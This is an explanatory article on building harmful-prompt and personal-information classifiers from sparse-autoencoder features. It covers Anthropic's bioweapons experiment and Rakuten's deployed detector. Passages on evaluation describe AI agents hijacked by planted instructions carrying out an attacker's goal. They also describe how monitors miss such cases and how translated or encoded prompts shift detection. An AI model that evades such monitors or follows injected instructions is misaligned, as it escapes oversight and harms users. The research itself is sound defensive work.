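# Sparse-autoencoder features as working classifiers: the reported cases and how far they generalize

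## How a classifier is built from learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is a feature (some papers say "latent"), and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security hole in code. SAEs are one form of dictionary learning, which finds a set of reusable components that add up to the data. Researchers built SAEs to find out what happens inside language models.

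The same features can also be used as inputs to a classifier, a small program trained on labelled examples to decide, for instance, whether a message asks for help with a weapon or contains somebody's home address. The evidence that this works in practice comes largely from two examples: an experiment on bioweapons-related prompts by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a detector of personal information deployed by Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The two classifiers have much the same parts.

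Classifying from a model's internals is useful mostly because it is cheaper than having a second language model read the message. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a second model of similar ability can double the cost of handling a request. The monitored model computes its internal state anyway, so the small classifier is the only extra expense. An SAE adds a step between the monitored model and the classifier.

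### From a message to a list of features

In an invented example, a user asks a language model how to make anthrax spread more easily and wants the answer in 2,000 words with italic headers. The model first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector, a list of numbers that the next layer operates on. These vectors are the raw activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open model that supplies the activations for Rakuten's detector, each vector has 4,096 entries. A message of 30 tokens produces 30 vectors per layer. Each token's vector also carries information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "headers" contains some information about "anthrax".

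Most builders take activations from near the middle of the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. They used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, partly because its vectors are shorter than those of the main alternative and so take less compute to process.

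A single entry of a raw activation vector rarely means anything on its own. The usual explanation is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that they fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Templeton and colleagues treat both claims as hypotheses. If both hold, searching for a very large set of directions, with only a few in use at any moment, should reveal the concepts.

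An SAE carries out that search with two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into $F$ feature values, where $F$ is much larger than the length of $\mathbf{x}$. The decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has an encoder vector $\mathbf{u}_i$, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction; $a_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimize a loss with two terms:

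$$\text{loss} = \text{average over } \mathbf{x} \text{ of } \Big( \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert \Big)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for fewer active features. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every feature value and doubling every decoder vector.

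The SAE trains on activations from ordinary text, without labels. A person or another language model names the features afterwards by inspecting the passages on which each is most active.

The equations above describe the ReLU design, in which the penalty shrinks weak feature values to zero. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because it keeps the $k$ largest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so a token with a lot of content can have more than $k$ active features and a token with little content can have fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and penalizes the number of active features instead of the size of their values.

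The later designs address a defect in the ReLU design, whose penalty shrinks useful feature values along with useless ones, even when the SAE has picked the right features (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*). With BatchTopK, however, the features active on one token depend on which other tokens share its batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore replace the quota with a single fixed threshold after training. On their test data, the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) counts BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

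The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A classifier trained on features alone has no access to the unexplained part, which is up to 35% of the variance.

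Sparse-autoencoder features are a fixed function of the raw activations, so they cannot hold information that the activations lack. The activations are in turn a fixed function of the text, and Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proves that they add nothing when the whole text and an unlimited choice of classifiers are available. Any gain from features must therefore come from how they represent the information. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, hypothesize that if a handful of features already correspond to concepts, a small classifier should find the right rule more easily, especially when the training data are scarce or flawed. The empirical evidence on this is mixed.

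### From features to a score

A classifier needs only the encoder, so the decoder is unnecessary after training. For the anthrax message, the encoder produces 30 lists of feature values, one per token, but the operator needs one verdict. Pooling combines each feature's per-token values into one value for the message. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's values, on the assumption that the model has combined information from the whole message by then. Mean pooling averages each feature's values over all tokens. Max pooling takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the message, so the pathogen feature keeps its full value even if only the word "anthrax" activates it.

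The choice of pooling method has large effects, which are easiest to see in long inputs. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested classifiers for cyberattack requests on prompts that contained whole code repositories. A linear classifier with mean pooling flagged only 0.5% of the harmless prompts but missed 99% of the attacks, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones. A version that took the maximum of a moving average of the same kind of scores missed under 2% of the attacks but flagged 13.6% of the harmless prompts, because a longer text is more likely to contain a stretch that scores high by chance.

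No pooling rule works best on every dataset. The research group EleutherAI found mean pooling better than last-token pooling on one collection of datasets and worse on another. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, the write-up of Anthropic's experiment, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues estimate that max pooling gives about a hundred times as many active features per prompt as last-token pooling. The extra features give the classifier more to learn from, but also more coincidences to fit. Some tasks need no pooling. Rakuten's detector labels each token separately, as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these, because its purpose is to find and filter out personal information.

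Interpretability researchers call a small classifier on a model's internals a probe. A dense probe takes raw activations as its input, and an SAE probe takes features. In the simplest case both are logistic regressions, which multiply each input $z_i$ by a weight $w_i$, add a constant called the bias, and squeeze the resulting score into a probability:

$$s = \sum_i w_i z_i + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

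Training sets the weights and the bias so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The language model and the SAE stay frozen. Decision trees and other classifiers can replace the logistic regression.

An attention probe learns its own pooling. It has two weight vectors: $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much each token counts, and $\mathbf{v}$ determines what each token contributes. In the version that Kantamneni and colleagues used, the score for a message with activations $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$ is

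$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t)$$

The fraction is a token's attention weight, and the weights sum to one. If $\mathbf{q}$ is zero, every token gets equal weight and the formula reduces to mean pooling. Attention probes usually run on raw activations, which makes them a harder baseline for SAE probes to beat than a dense probe with a fixed pooling rule.

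An SAE probe may have tens of thousands or even millions of inputs but only a few thousand labelled messages to train on, so some features will match the labels by chance. Regularization limits this by adding a penalty for large weights to the training loss. L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and drives most weights to exactly zero. L2 regularization penalizes the sum of their squares, which makes all the weights smaller but seldom removes any. Bricken and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both used L1 on features and L2 on raw activations. L1 suits features if only a few of them carry the concept, because it removes most of the others. In raw activations the concept is probably spread across most of the entries, so discarding entries would lose part of it. Kantamneni and colleagues also reduced the number of features beforehand, keeping only the 16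 or 128 whose average values differed most between the two classes.

Now the anthrax message can get its score. The numbers here are invented, though the two features resemble ones that turned up in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose that after max pooling only two active features have weights other than zero. "Dangerous pathogen" has the value 2.0 and a weight of +1.2. "Formatting request" has the value 1.5 and a weight of −1.0. The bias is −0.5. Then

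$$s = 1.2 \times 2.0 - 1.0 \times 1.5 - 0.5 = 0.4, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4}} \approx 0.60$$

If the user leaves out the word count and the italic headers, the formatting feature falls to zero, which raises the score to 1.9 and the probability to about 0.87. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags the plain request but lets the formatted one through, even though the dangerous part is the same in both.

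The negative weight is a mistake that the classifier learned from its training data, in which harmless messages happened to contain more formatting instructions. Anyone who reads the two weights can spot it, whereas in a dense probe the same mistake would be spread over thousands of unlabeled weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution in general terms that a feature can be useful for prediction even if the language model itself doesn't rely on it. The weights therefore explain the classifier's score, but not how the language model would have arrived at its answer.

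The operator sets the threshold separately, based on which errors they most want to avoid. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimizing a weighted sum of errors. They gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security.

### Measuring the classifier

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

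All four depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), does not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 means perfect ranking. Kantamneni and colleagues used AUC because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, which is reasonable for comparing probes. An operator deciding whether to switch on a probe also needs to know how it performs at a particular threshold.

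In a second invented example, a service receives a million messages, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful messages | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 harmless messages | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Precision is 950 out of 10,940, or just under 9%, so there are more than ten false flags for every correct one. Yet any classifier with this recall and false-positive rate has an AUROC of at least 0.94. F1 reflects the low precision only if the test set has a realistic share of harmful messages. This classifier's F1 would be 0.97 on a test set that is half harmful, but it is 0.16 on the million messages. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to drop to roughly one in a thousand.

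Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful cases in the traffic,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-positive rate}}$$

One paper's detectors used records of AI agents' tool calls to flag agents hijacked by planted instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision also varied with the type of harmless session. It was 0.117 against ordinary sessions only and 0.039 against harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

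The harm done by a precision of 9% depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the system blocks them, it wrongly refuses nearly 10,000 in every million messages it receives. If it sends them to a slower, more careful check, that check has to handle about 1.1% of the traffic, which may be a manageable load.

In a harder case, Gao tested a probe on the activations of an AI agent exposed to planted instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to carry out the attacker's goal. The sample is small, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but it shows that a probe can rank cases well overall and still fail at the low false-alarm rates that operators need.

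Part of the difficulty is how false alarms are counted. Gao set the false-alarm limit per case, and each case consisted of ten attempts. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in ten attempts is about 40%. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that runs on every turn of a conversation, or on every token.

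Setting a strict threshold also requires data. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate stays below 5%, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. The guarantee holds only if live traffic resembles those examples. In Gao's tests of a mismatch between the two, called distribution shift, thresholds meant for a 10% false-positive rate produced 19% to 20%.

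### Experiments, released tools and deployed systems

Reports of working classifiers cover experiments, released tools and deployed systems. In an experiment, researchers train a classifier and score it on datasets they hold. Testing it on a stored sample of real users' messages is still an experiment, though a more informative one. A released tool is code or a trained model that others can run, such as EleutherAI's installable attention-probe library. A deployed system runs on real users' traffic, and a tool's release is not evidence that anyone has deployed it.

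Deployment is limited evidence of a classifier's accuracy, because operators weigh price, speed and privacy as well as error rates, and may never have tried the best alternative. A controlled experiment can determine which of two probes makes fewer mistakes on the same data, but it leaves out the rare targets and unusual inputs of live traffic, and nobody has to deal with its false alarms.

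## Anthropic's experiment on bioweapons-related prompts

Bricken and seven other Anthropic researchers published the experiment on bioweapons-related prompts in October 2024. They asked readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. That seems about right, because most of the differences they found are small, and they only guess at the cause of some of the more surprising ones. Researchers at MIT, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since compared their own results with the experiment.

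Researchers already knew that dense probes make good classifiers. Bricken and colleagues wanted to know whether features could beat them, or at least add something by being easier to interpret. Developers have other ways to prevent harmful outputs, such as fine-tuning or system prompt instructions. The team hoped that a classifier would fail on different messages than those measures do, so that developers could use it in addition to them.

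### Adding biology to the SAE

A month earlier, four of the same researchers had reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) finding few features specific to bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the SAE with 34 million features. The closest matches concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs.

This gap follows from how an SAE is trained. The training loss is averaged over all the text, so a feature for a rare topic hardly lowers it, and most features go to more common topics. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) note in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurred predicted whether Anthropic's earlier SAEs learned a feature for it.

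The team therefore added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training data. Afterwards, the most important feature for predicting harmful prompts responded to passages about modifying pathogens, for instance to keep a virus infectious for longer. Another important feature responded to passages about the dispersal of viral particles.

The remedy worked, but it makes SAEs somewhat less appealing. In principle, one SAE supplies features for any classifier built later. If the SAE needs extra data on each topic, a developer who wants to detect a new kind of harm may have to retrain it, whereas a dense probe needs only labelled examples.

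### The models and the prompts

The classifier experiment used Claude 3 Sonnet, with an SAE of one million features, and an 18-layer language model that Anthropic had also used in other interpretability research. Anthropic trained the SAEs for both models on extra biology data. One kind of classifier used SAE features and the other used raw activations, both taken from the residual stream at the middle layer.

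The task was to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. Some of the harmless prompts were close to the subject, such as one in which a self-described biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia.

The team trained all the classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several held-out synthetic sets and one set written by people. "Synthetic_1" came from the same distribution as the training data, and the team used it to choose the strength of the L1 and L2 penalties. In the Sonnet run, the team used "synthetic_2" as the validation set, so the scores on it are probably slightly too high for both kinds of classifier. "Synthetic_3" contained the prompts of "synthetic_2" translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted into encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

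The human-written set deserves the most attention, because people also write most of the messages that a deployed classifier would have to judge.

### Accuracy

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 18-layer model, synthetic prompts | Max-pooled features equal to raw activations or slightly better |
| 18-layer model, human-written prompts | Last-token classifiers better than max-pooled ones |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, synthetic prompts | Max-pooled features best |
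| Claude 3 Sonnet, human-written prompts | Raw activations slightly better than features |
| Translated and encoded prompts | AUROC of 0.96 for features, 0.90 for raw activations |

Features did best on translated and encoded prompts. The feature classifier ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 4% of pairs, compared with about 10% for the raw-activation classifier. The SAE in this test was trained on a data mix that was 90% biology. The gap was smaller on "synthetic_2", which contains the same prompts in their original form, so most of the advantage seems to come from the change of format.

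A plausible explanation is that many of Sonnet's features respond to the same concept in several languages, as Templeton and colleagues had found. If a pathogen feature is active on Korean text as well as English, the weight that the classifier learned for it from English prompts also applies to Korean prompts. A dense probe does not separate the concept from the language in this way, and some of its weights may fit properties of English text.

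Bricken and colleagues also give an example in which the student's question about pneumonia is written in texting shorthand. The raw-activation classifier labelled the long form and the shorthand differently, while the feature classifier correctly labelled both as harmless. They suggest that feature classifiers may generalize better to other input formats. However, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI found that feature probes trained on English text generalized worse to other languages than dense probes did.

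The human-written prompts are a different kind of distribution shift. The subject and language stay roughly the same, but the phrasing, level of detail and writer's habits change. Features did slightly worse on these prompts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that features generalize better to a new language or encoding, but it gives no reason to expect them to generalize better to prompts from real people. Real users may also write in another language, such as Korean, which would combine the two shifts.

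### Pooling

Three choices greatly affected accuracy: how to pool the tokens, whether to use conversation tags consistently, and whether to add biology data to the SAE's training. Pooling mattered most for the comparison with raw activations. According to Bricken and colleagues, max pooling allowed features to outperform raw activations on every synthetic dataset.

Max pooling suits features because each feature has its own entry in the list. In raw activations, taking the maximum of each entry separately can destroy the combination of entries that stands for a concept. In symbols, a probe with weights $w_i$ would ideally use the highest score that any token $t$ reaches, but max pooling the raw entries $x_{t,i}$ gives it something else:

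$$\max_t \sum_i w_i x_{t,i} \;\neq\; \sum_i w_i \max_t x_{t,i}$$

In an invented example, each token's activation vector has two entries, and the strength of the pathogen concept is the first entry minus the second. The token "anthrax" has activations (2, −2), which gives a strength of 4, and the token "headers" has (−1, 3), which gives −4. Max pooling each entry across the two tokens produces (2, 3), which has a strength of −1, so the pooled vector no longer shows that a pathogen was mentioned. A pathogen feature with the value 4 on "anthrax" and 0 on "headers" would pool to 4.

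Kantamneni and colleagues' main objection to the experiment is that Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the raw activations as well as the features, and max-pooling doesn't suit a dense probe. On 60 datasets of their own, Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooled raw activations worked poorly. When they let dense probes use attention pooling instead, max-pooled features lost more than half of their wins.

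The objection is sound, although it may apply less to Anthropic's data than to theirs. Bricken and colleagues report that max pooling also beat last-token pooling for raw activations on the synthetic sets. They note that both pooling rules discard information, and suggest that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to settle the question with the original prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to them, and could say only that the bioweapons data might belong to the small share of datasets on which features do better.

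Last-token pooling did better on the human-written prompts, reversing the ranking of the pooling rules. Bricken and colleagues are unsure why, but they guess that the many extra active features let the classifier overfit to the synthetic data, which contains spurious correlations such as the one between formatting instructions and harmlessness.

Overfitting of this kind is hard to prevent with regularization. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran a similar project at Google DeepMind, distinguish noise, which is specific to the training examples, from spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original distribution but fail outside it. A validation set from the same source as the training data, such as "synthetic_1", can reveal overfitting to noise but not reliance on a spurious correlation. If harmless prompts in both sets tend to ask for 2,000 words and italic headers, relying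 on that pattern improves the validation score, so tuning will favour a penalty weak enough to let the classifier use it.

The benefit of pooling also depends on where the evidence appears in the message. Smith and colleagues tested probes for harmful intent on one of Google's Gemma models and found that max pooling did only slightly better than reading a single fixed position. They suspect that the model had already collected the relevant information at the token marking the end of the user's turn. In a bioweapons prompt the evidence may be more scattered, with a pathogen in one sentence and a method of dispersal in another, which would favour max pooling.

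### Conversation tags and biology data

Chat models train on transcripts in which tags show whether the human or the assistant is speaking. Bricken and colleagues found that the datasets used to train the language model, the SAE, and the feature classifier must either all include these Human/Assistant tags or all omit them. Adding the tags to the classifier's data, so that it matched the other two datasets, improved the feature classifier's accuracy.

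This is probably because a tag at the start of a prompt can shift the activations of everything after it, so an SAE trained only on tagged text has to encode unfamiliar vectors when the tags are missing. Consistent tags also mattered for raw activations, so they are more a requirement for a fair comparison than an advantage for either method. It is also easy to get the tags wrong when applying a pretrained SAE to a chat model.

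Adding more biology data to the SAE's training further improved results on every test set except the human-written one. Max pooling similarly helped on synthetic prompts but not on human-written ones. The added biology text was synthetic, so some of the new features may have captured the style of generated text about pathogens as well as the subject, in which case they would be most useful on other generated text. Bricken and colleagues did not test this.

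Smith and colleagues gained less from a similar approach. Fine-tuning their SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to dense probes, and adding the probes' training prompts to that data made no significant difference. Their target, harmful intent of any kind, is much broader than bioweapons, so their SAEs may already have had most of the features that the extra prompts could supply. The two results are compatible if topic data helps mainly when the topic is narrow and rare.

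### What the SAE leaves behind

The residual is the part of the activation vector that the SAE's reconstruction misses:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

Bricken and colleagues checked whether features did worse in some tests because the SAE had dropped information the classifier needed. They trained a logistic regression on the residuals alone, with its own L2 penalty, and recorded its predicted probability for each prompt. They then trained the usual L1 classifier on the features plus this probability.

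Where features had done worse than raw activations, the extra input closed the gap. The example shown is a Sonnet run with last-token pooling. This is evidence that the residual contained useful information about the prompts that the classifier could not get from the features.

The experiment also found that classifiers trained on the residual alone performed about as well as those trained on the features or the raw activations. This is the stranger finding, because a classifier trained on the residual should have done badly if the SAE had neatly separated the concepts from it.

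Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but they suggest that the cause could be shrinkage, the defect of ReLU SAEs that makes feature values too small. Suppose that an activation vector contains the pathogen direction with a strength of 2.0, but the SAE gives the pathogen feature a value of only 1.7. The remaining 0.3 stays in the residual, in the same direction, and a logistic regression can make up for its small size with a large weight. If so, the residual contains information about the concept even though the SAE has a feature for it.

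Shrinkage probably doesn't account for everything in the residual. Engels and colleagues studied the residuals of SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, using the TopK and JumpReLU designs, which shrink feature values much less. They tried to predict the residual from the original activation vector with a linear map, and could typically account for about half of it. If the map had only been undoing shrinkage, its prediction would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activation vector, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was around 0.5. They interpret this to mean that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces, which are whole groups of directions. Any concept that lies partly in such a subspace would be available to a probe on the residual but missing from the features.

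Anthropic's SAEs used the older design, so shrinkage may have played a larger part in its experiment. Another possible explanation is that harmful and harmless synthetic prompts differ in so many ways that almost any large piece of the activations is enough to tell them apart. In that case, the residual's good score is only weak evidence about bioweapons concepts in particular.

Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on SAE reconstructions, which contain only what the features preserve. With the original SAEs, these probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the raw activations when the test data resembled the training data, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. If this holds more generally, the information lost in reconstruction matters little on familiar data but considerably more when the inputs change.

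The residual test points to two problems with using features as a monitor. First, the absence of an active pathogen feature is weak evidence that the model's activations contain nothing about pathogens, since much of the signal can lie outside the features. Second, the obvious fix is to add a classifier on the residual, but this gives up some of the interpretability that made features attractive, because the classifier's probability is as hard to interpret as a dense probe's score. A dense probe on the raw activations already has access to both the reconstruction and the residual.

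### The authors' verdict

Bricken and colleagues don't recommend features as a general replacement for dense probes. They call raw activations a strong baseline and say that using features adds significant complexity. In their procedure, someone has to train an SAE for the model, probably add data on the topic, match the conversation tags across three datasets and choose a pooling rule, all before fitting the same logistic regression that a dense probe would use. They think raw activations may be the better choice where accuracy matters more than the specific benefits of features. The benefits they have in mind come mostly from readability, which helped them discover the formatting problem and build small decision trees that a person can follow, though the trees were less accurate than logistic regression.

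They reported no deployment. In later research on cheaper safety classifiers, Anthropic tested linear probes on the model's activations.

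## Rakuten's deployed detector of personal information

Rakuten's customers type names, addresses and phone numbers into messages to its AI agents, and the company wanted to remove this personally identifiable information (PII) before processing the messages further. It developed a detector with Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. The detector had to work on customers' messages without having trained on any of them, whereas Anthropic's classifier only had to judge prompts that researchers had put together for it.

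Nam Nguyen and eleven colleagues at Goodfire and Rakuten described the detector in October 2025 in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. They call it the first known enterprise application of SAEs to language-model guardrails, which are checks on what goes into or comes out of a model. Outsiders can't easily verify this claim because few companies publish how their guardrails work. The two companies had been working together since at least December 2024, when Goodfire named Rakuten among the early users of Ember, its platform for working with a model's features.

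### The task

The detector labels each token as a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Mark Bissell of Goodfire explained why in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast: Rakuten could not have used a single label for the whole message to identify which parts to remove.

The messages are in English and Japanese. The detector checks all of them, so it must use little compute. It also needs very high recall, because any PII it misses stays in the message. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, the aim was to keep PII from reaching outside language model providers.

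Privacy also prevented the team from training on customers' PII, though they could test on real messages. Goodfire therefore trained every method on synthetic messages written by a language model. Goodfire itself had no access to Rakuten's production data and could not predict how the real messages would differ from the synthetic ones.

Bissell also recalled that Japanese tokenization caused many bugs. He didn't describe them, but one likely difficulty is that a name may not begin or end where a token does, because Japanese has no spaces between words and a tokenizer may split one character into several tokens.

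### The system

Rakuten's detector reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small "sidecar" model that processes the same message as the main model. The main model itself can't be probed if another company runs it and keeps its activations private.

The system splits each message into chunks of at most 128 tokens, and neighbouring chunks share 32 tokens. For a message of 300 tokens, the chunks cover tokens 1 to 128, 97 to 224, and 193 to 300. A phone number on tokens 125 to 132 is cut off in the first chunk but complete in the second. Chunking is necessary because activation vectors grow in magnitude as more text precedes them, which can cause errors in a probe trained on short texts. The drawback is that the sidecar cannot use context from outside the chunk.

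The sidecar processes each chunk, and the detector takes every token's activation vector after layer 12. The SAE converts each 4,096-entry vector into 32,768 feature values, which go to the classifier.

Goodfire trained the SAE, a BatchTopK design, on general web text in both languages. After training, BatchTopK SAEs usually switch to a fixed threshold, but Goodfire kept a quota of active features and applied it across the token sequence. A token's features therefore depend slightly on the other tokens in its chunk, and a token in the overlap between two chunks may get different features in each.

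The classifier is a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. A tree classifies a token through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one input, such as whether a certain feature exceeds 0.8. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The random forest worked best on features, and XGBoost on raw activations.

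Decision trees probably suit SAE features better than raw activations. If the SAE has a feature for phone numbers, a tree may need only one split to use it, whereas a concept spread over hundreds of raw entries takes many splits to pin down. Logistic regression can weigh all the raw entries at once, which avoids this problem, yet it did worse than XGBoost on raw activations. The choice of trees is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage of features.

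### From synthetic to real messages

Goodfire compared the SAE probe with three kinds of alternative. The first was activation probes (also called dense probes), which applied XGBoost or a random forest to the raw activations. The second was attention probes, one using raw activations and the other using SAE features. The third was a fine-tuned (further trained) version of DeBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than generate it.

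DeBERTa is a strong competitor at detecting PII. In *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026), a fine-tuned DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.65 on a benchmark that combines ten PII datasets, while the best previously published system reached 0.17. Much of that gap arose because each published system covered only a few of the benchmark's PII types. Still, the score of 0.65 reflects how much harder it is to detect PII in general than to detect the four types Rakuten chose.

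All the methods were tested on three datasets. The first came from the same synthetic distribution as the training data. The second mixed examples from that distribution with new synthetic ones that imitated the formatting and class balance of production data. The third contained real messages from Rakuten, which varied more in format and length and had a different mix of PII types.

The scores count whole items, such as a full address, instead of single tokens. An exact match requires the predicted item to begin and end at the same tokens as the true one. A partial match requires the detector to flag at least half of the item's tokens as PII, even if it gets the type wrong, for example by labeling a phone number as an address. If the detector flags seven tokens of an eight-token address, or all eight plus the word before them, it gets a partial match but no exact match. If it flags three,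 it gets neither.

| Method | Input | Recall compared with the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Raw activations | Lower, with a much larger drop on real messages |
| Attention probes | Raw activations or SAE features | Lower, but more robust than the activation probes |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | The text itself | Equal on exact match, higher on partial match |

Goodfire plotted the recall scores but did not state them in the text. It described the difference in robustness between the SAE probe and the activation probes as particularly striking. The result surprised the team, given earlier findings such as those of Kantamneni and colleagues. Goodfire's head of product later attributed much of the result to noisy data.

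SAE features alone were not enough to produce good transfer to real messages. An attention probe using the same features as the random forest did worse on those messages, even after Goodfire searched widely for good settings and tried several variants. Goodfire suspects that attention probes did poorly because the task differs so much from those in earlier work, where they usually assigned one label to each text.

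The SAE probe and DeBERTa had equally many exact matches, but the probe had more items that failed even the partial match, meaning it missed them entirely or mostly. DeBERTa had more items that it found with the wrong boundaries. For a filter meant to stop PII from getting through, finding most of an address is usually better than missing it, so the comparison is worse for the probe than "equal on one metric, worse on the other" may sound.

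Neither metric measures quite what a privacy filter needs, which is the share of items whose every token it flags. That share must lie between the two:

$$\text{exact-match recall} \;\le\; \text{share of items fully flagged} \;\le\; \text{partial-match recall}$$

The two methods have the same lower bound, but DeBERTa has a higher upper bound. These bounds give no reason to think the probe would remove more items completely, though they don't prove that DeBERTa would.

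Two details of the procedure could make the results on real messages look slightly better than they would on new ones. The developers knew something about the real messages in advance, because creating the intermediate test set required knowing the formatting and class balance of production data. Goodfire also describes testing the probes and then selecting the best for deployment. If the scores on real messages guided that selection, the chosen probe's score is probably partly luck. This is unlikely to explain a large difference in scores, but it could affect a close comparison.

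Goodfire's comparison also lacks a simple rule-based baseline. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, describe rule-based systems as highly precise on structured items such as emails and phone numbers, but weaker on names and free-form addresses. They use rules for the structured types in their own pipeline. Two of Rakuten's four types are structured, so part of the probe's score may come from items that a much simpler program would also have caught.

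### Choosing the probe over the fine-tuned model

Goodfire admits that in some cases nobody should choose a probe over a smaller fine-tuned model that does as well or better. Its main argument for probes is that they make it easier to add new categories later. If Rakuten also wanted to detect bank account numbers with a fine-tuned model, it would have to either train the model further and check that it hadn't become worse at finding names, or train a second model and run both. With a sidecar already running, Rakuten would only have to train another small classifier on activations that the sidecar already computes. The existing probes would keep the same accuracy because nothing they depend on would change.

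Any probe on a sidecar has this advantage. Dense probes are even easier to add because they need no SAE.

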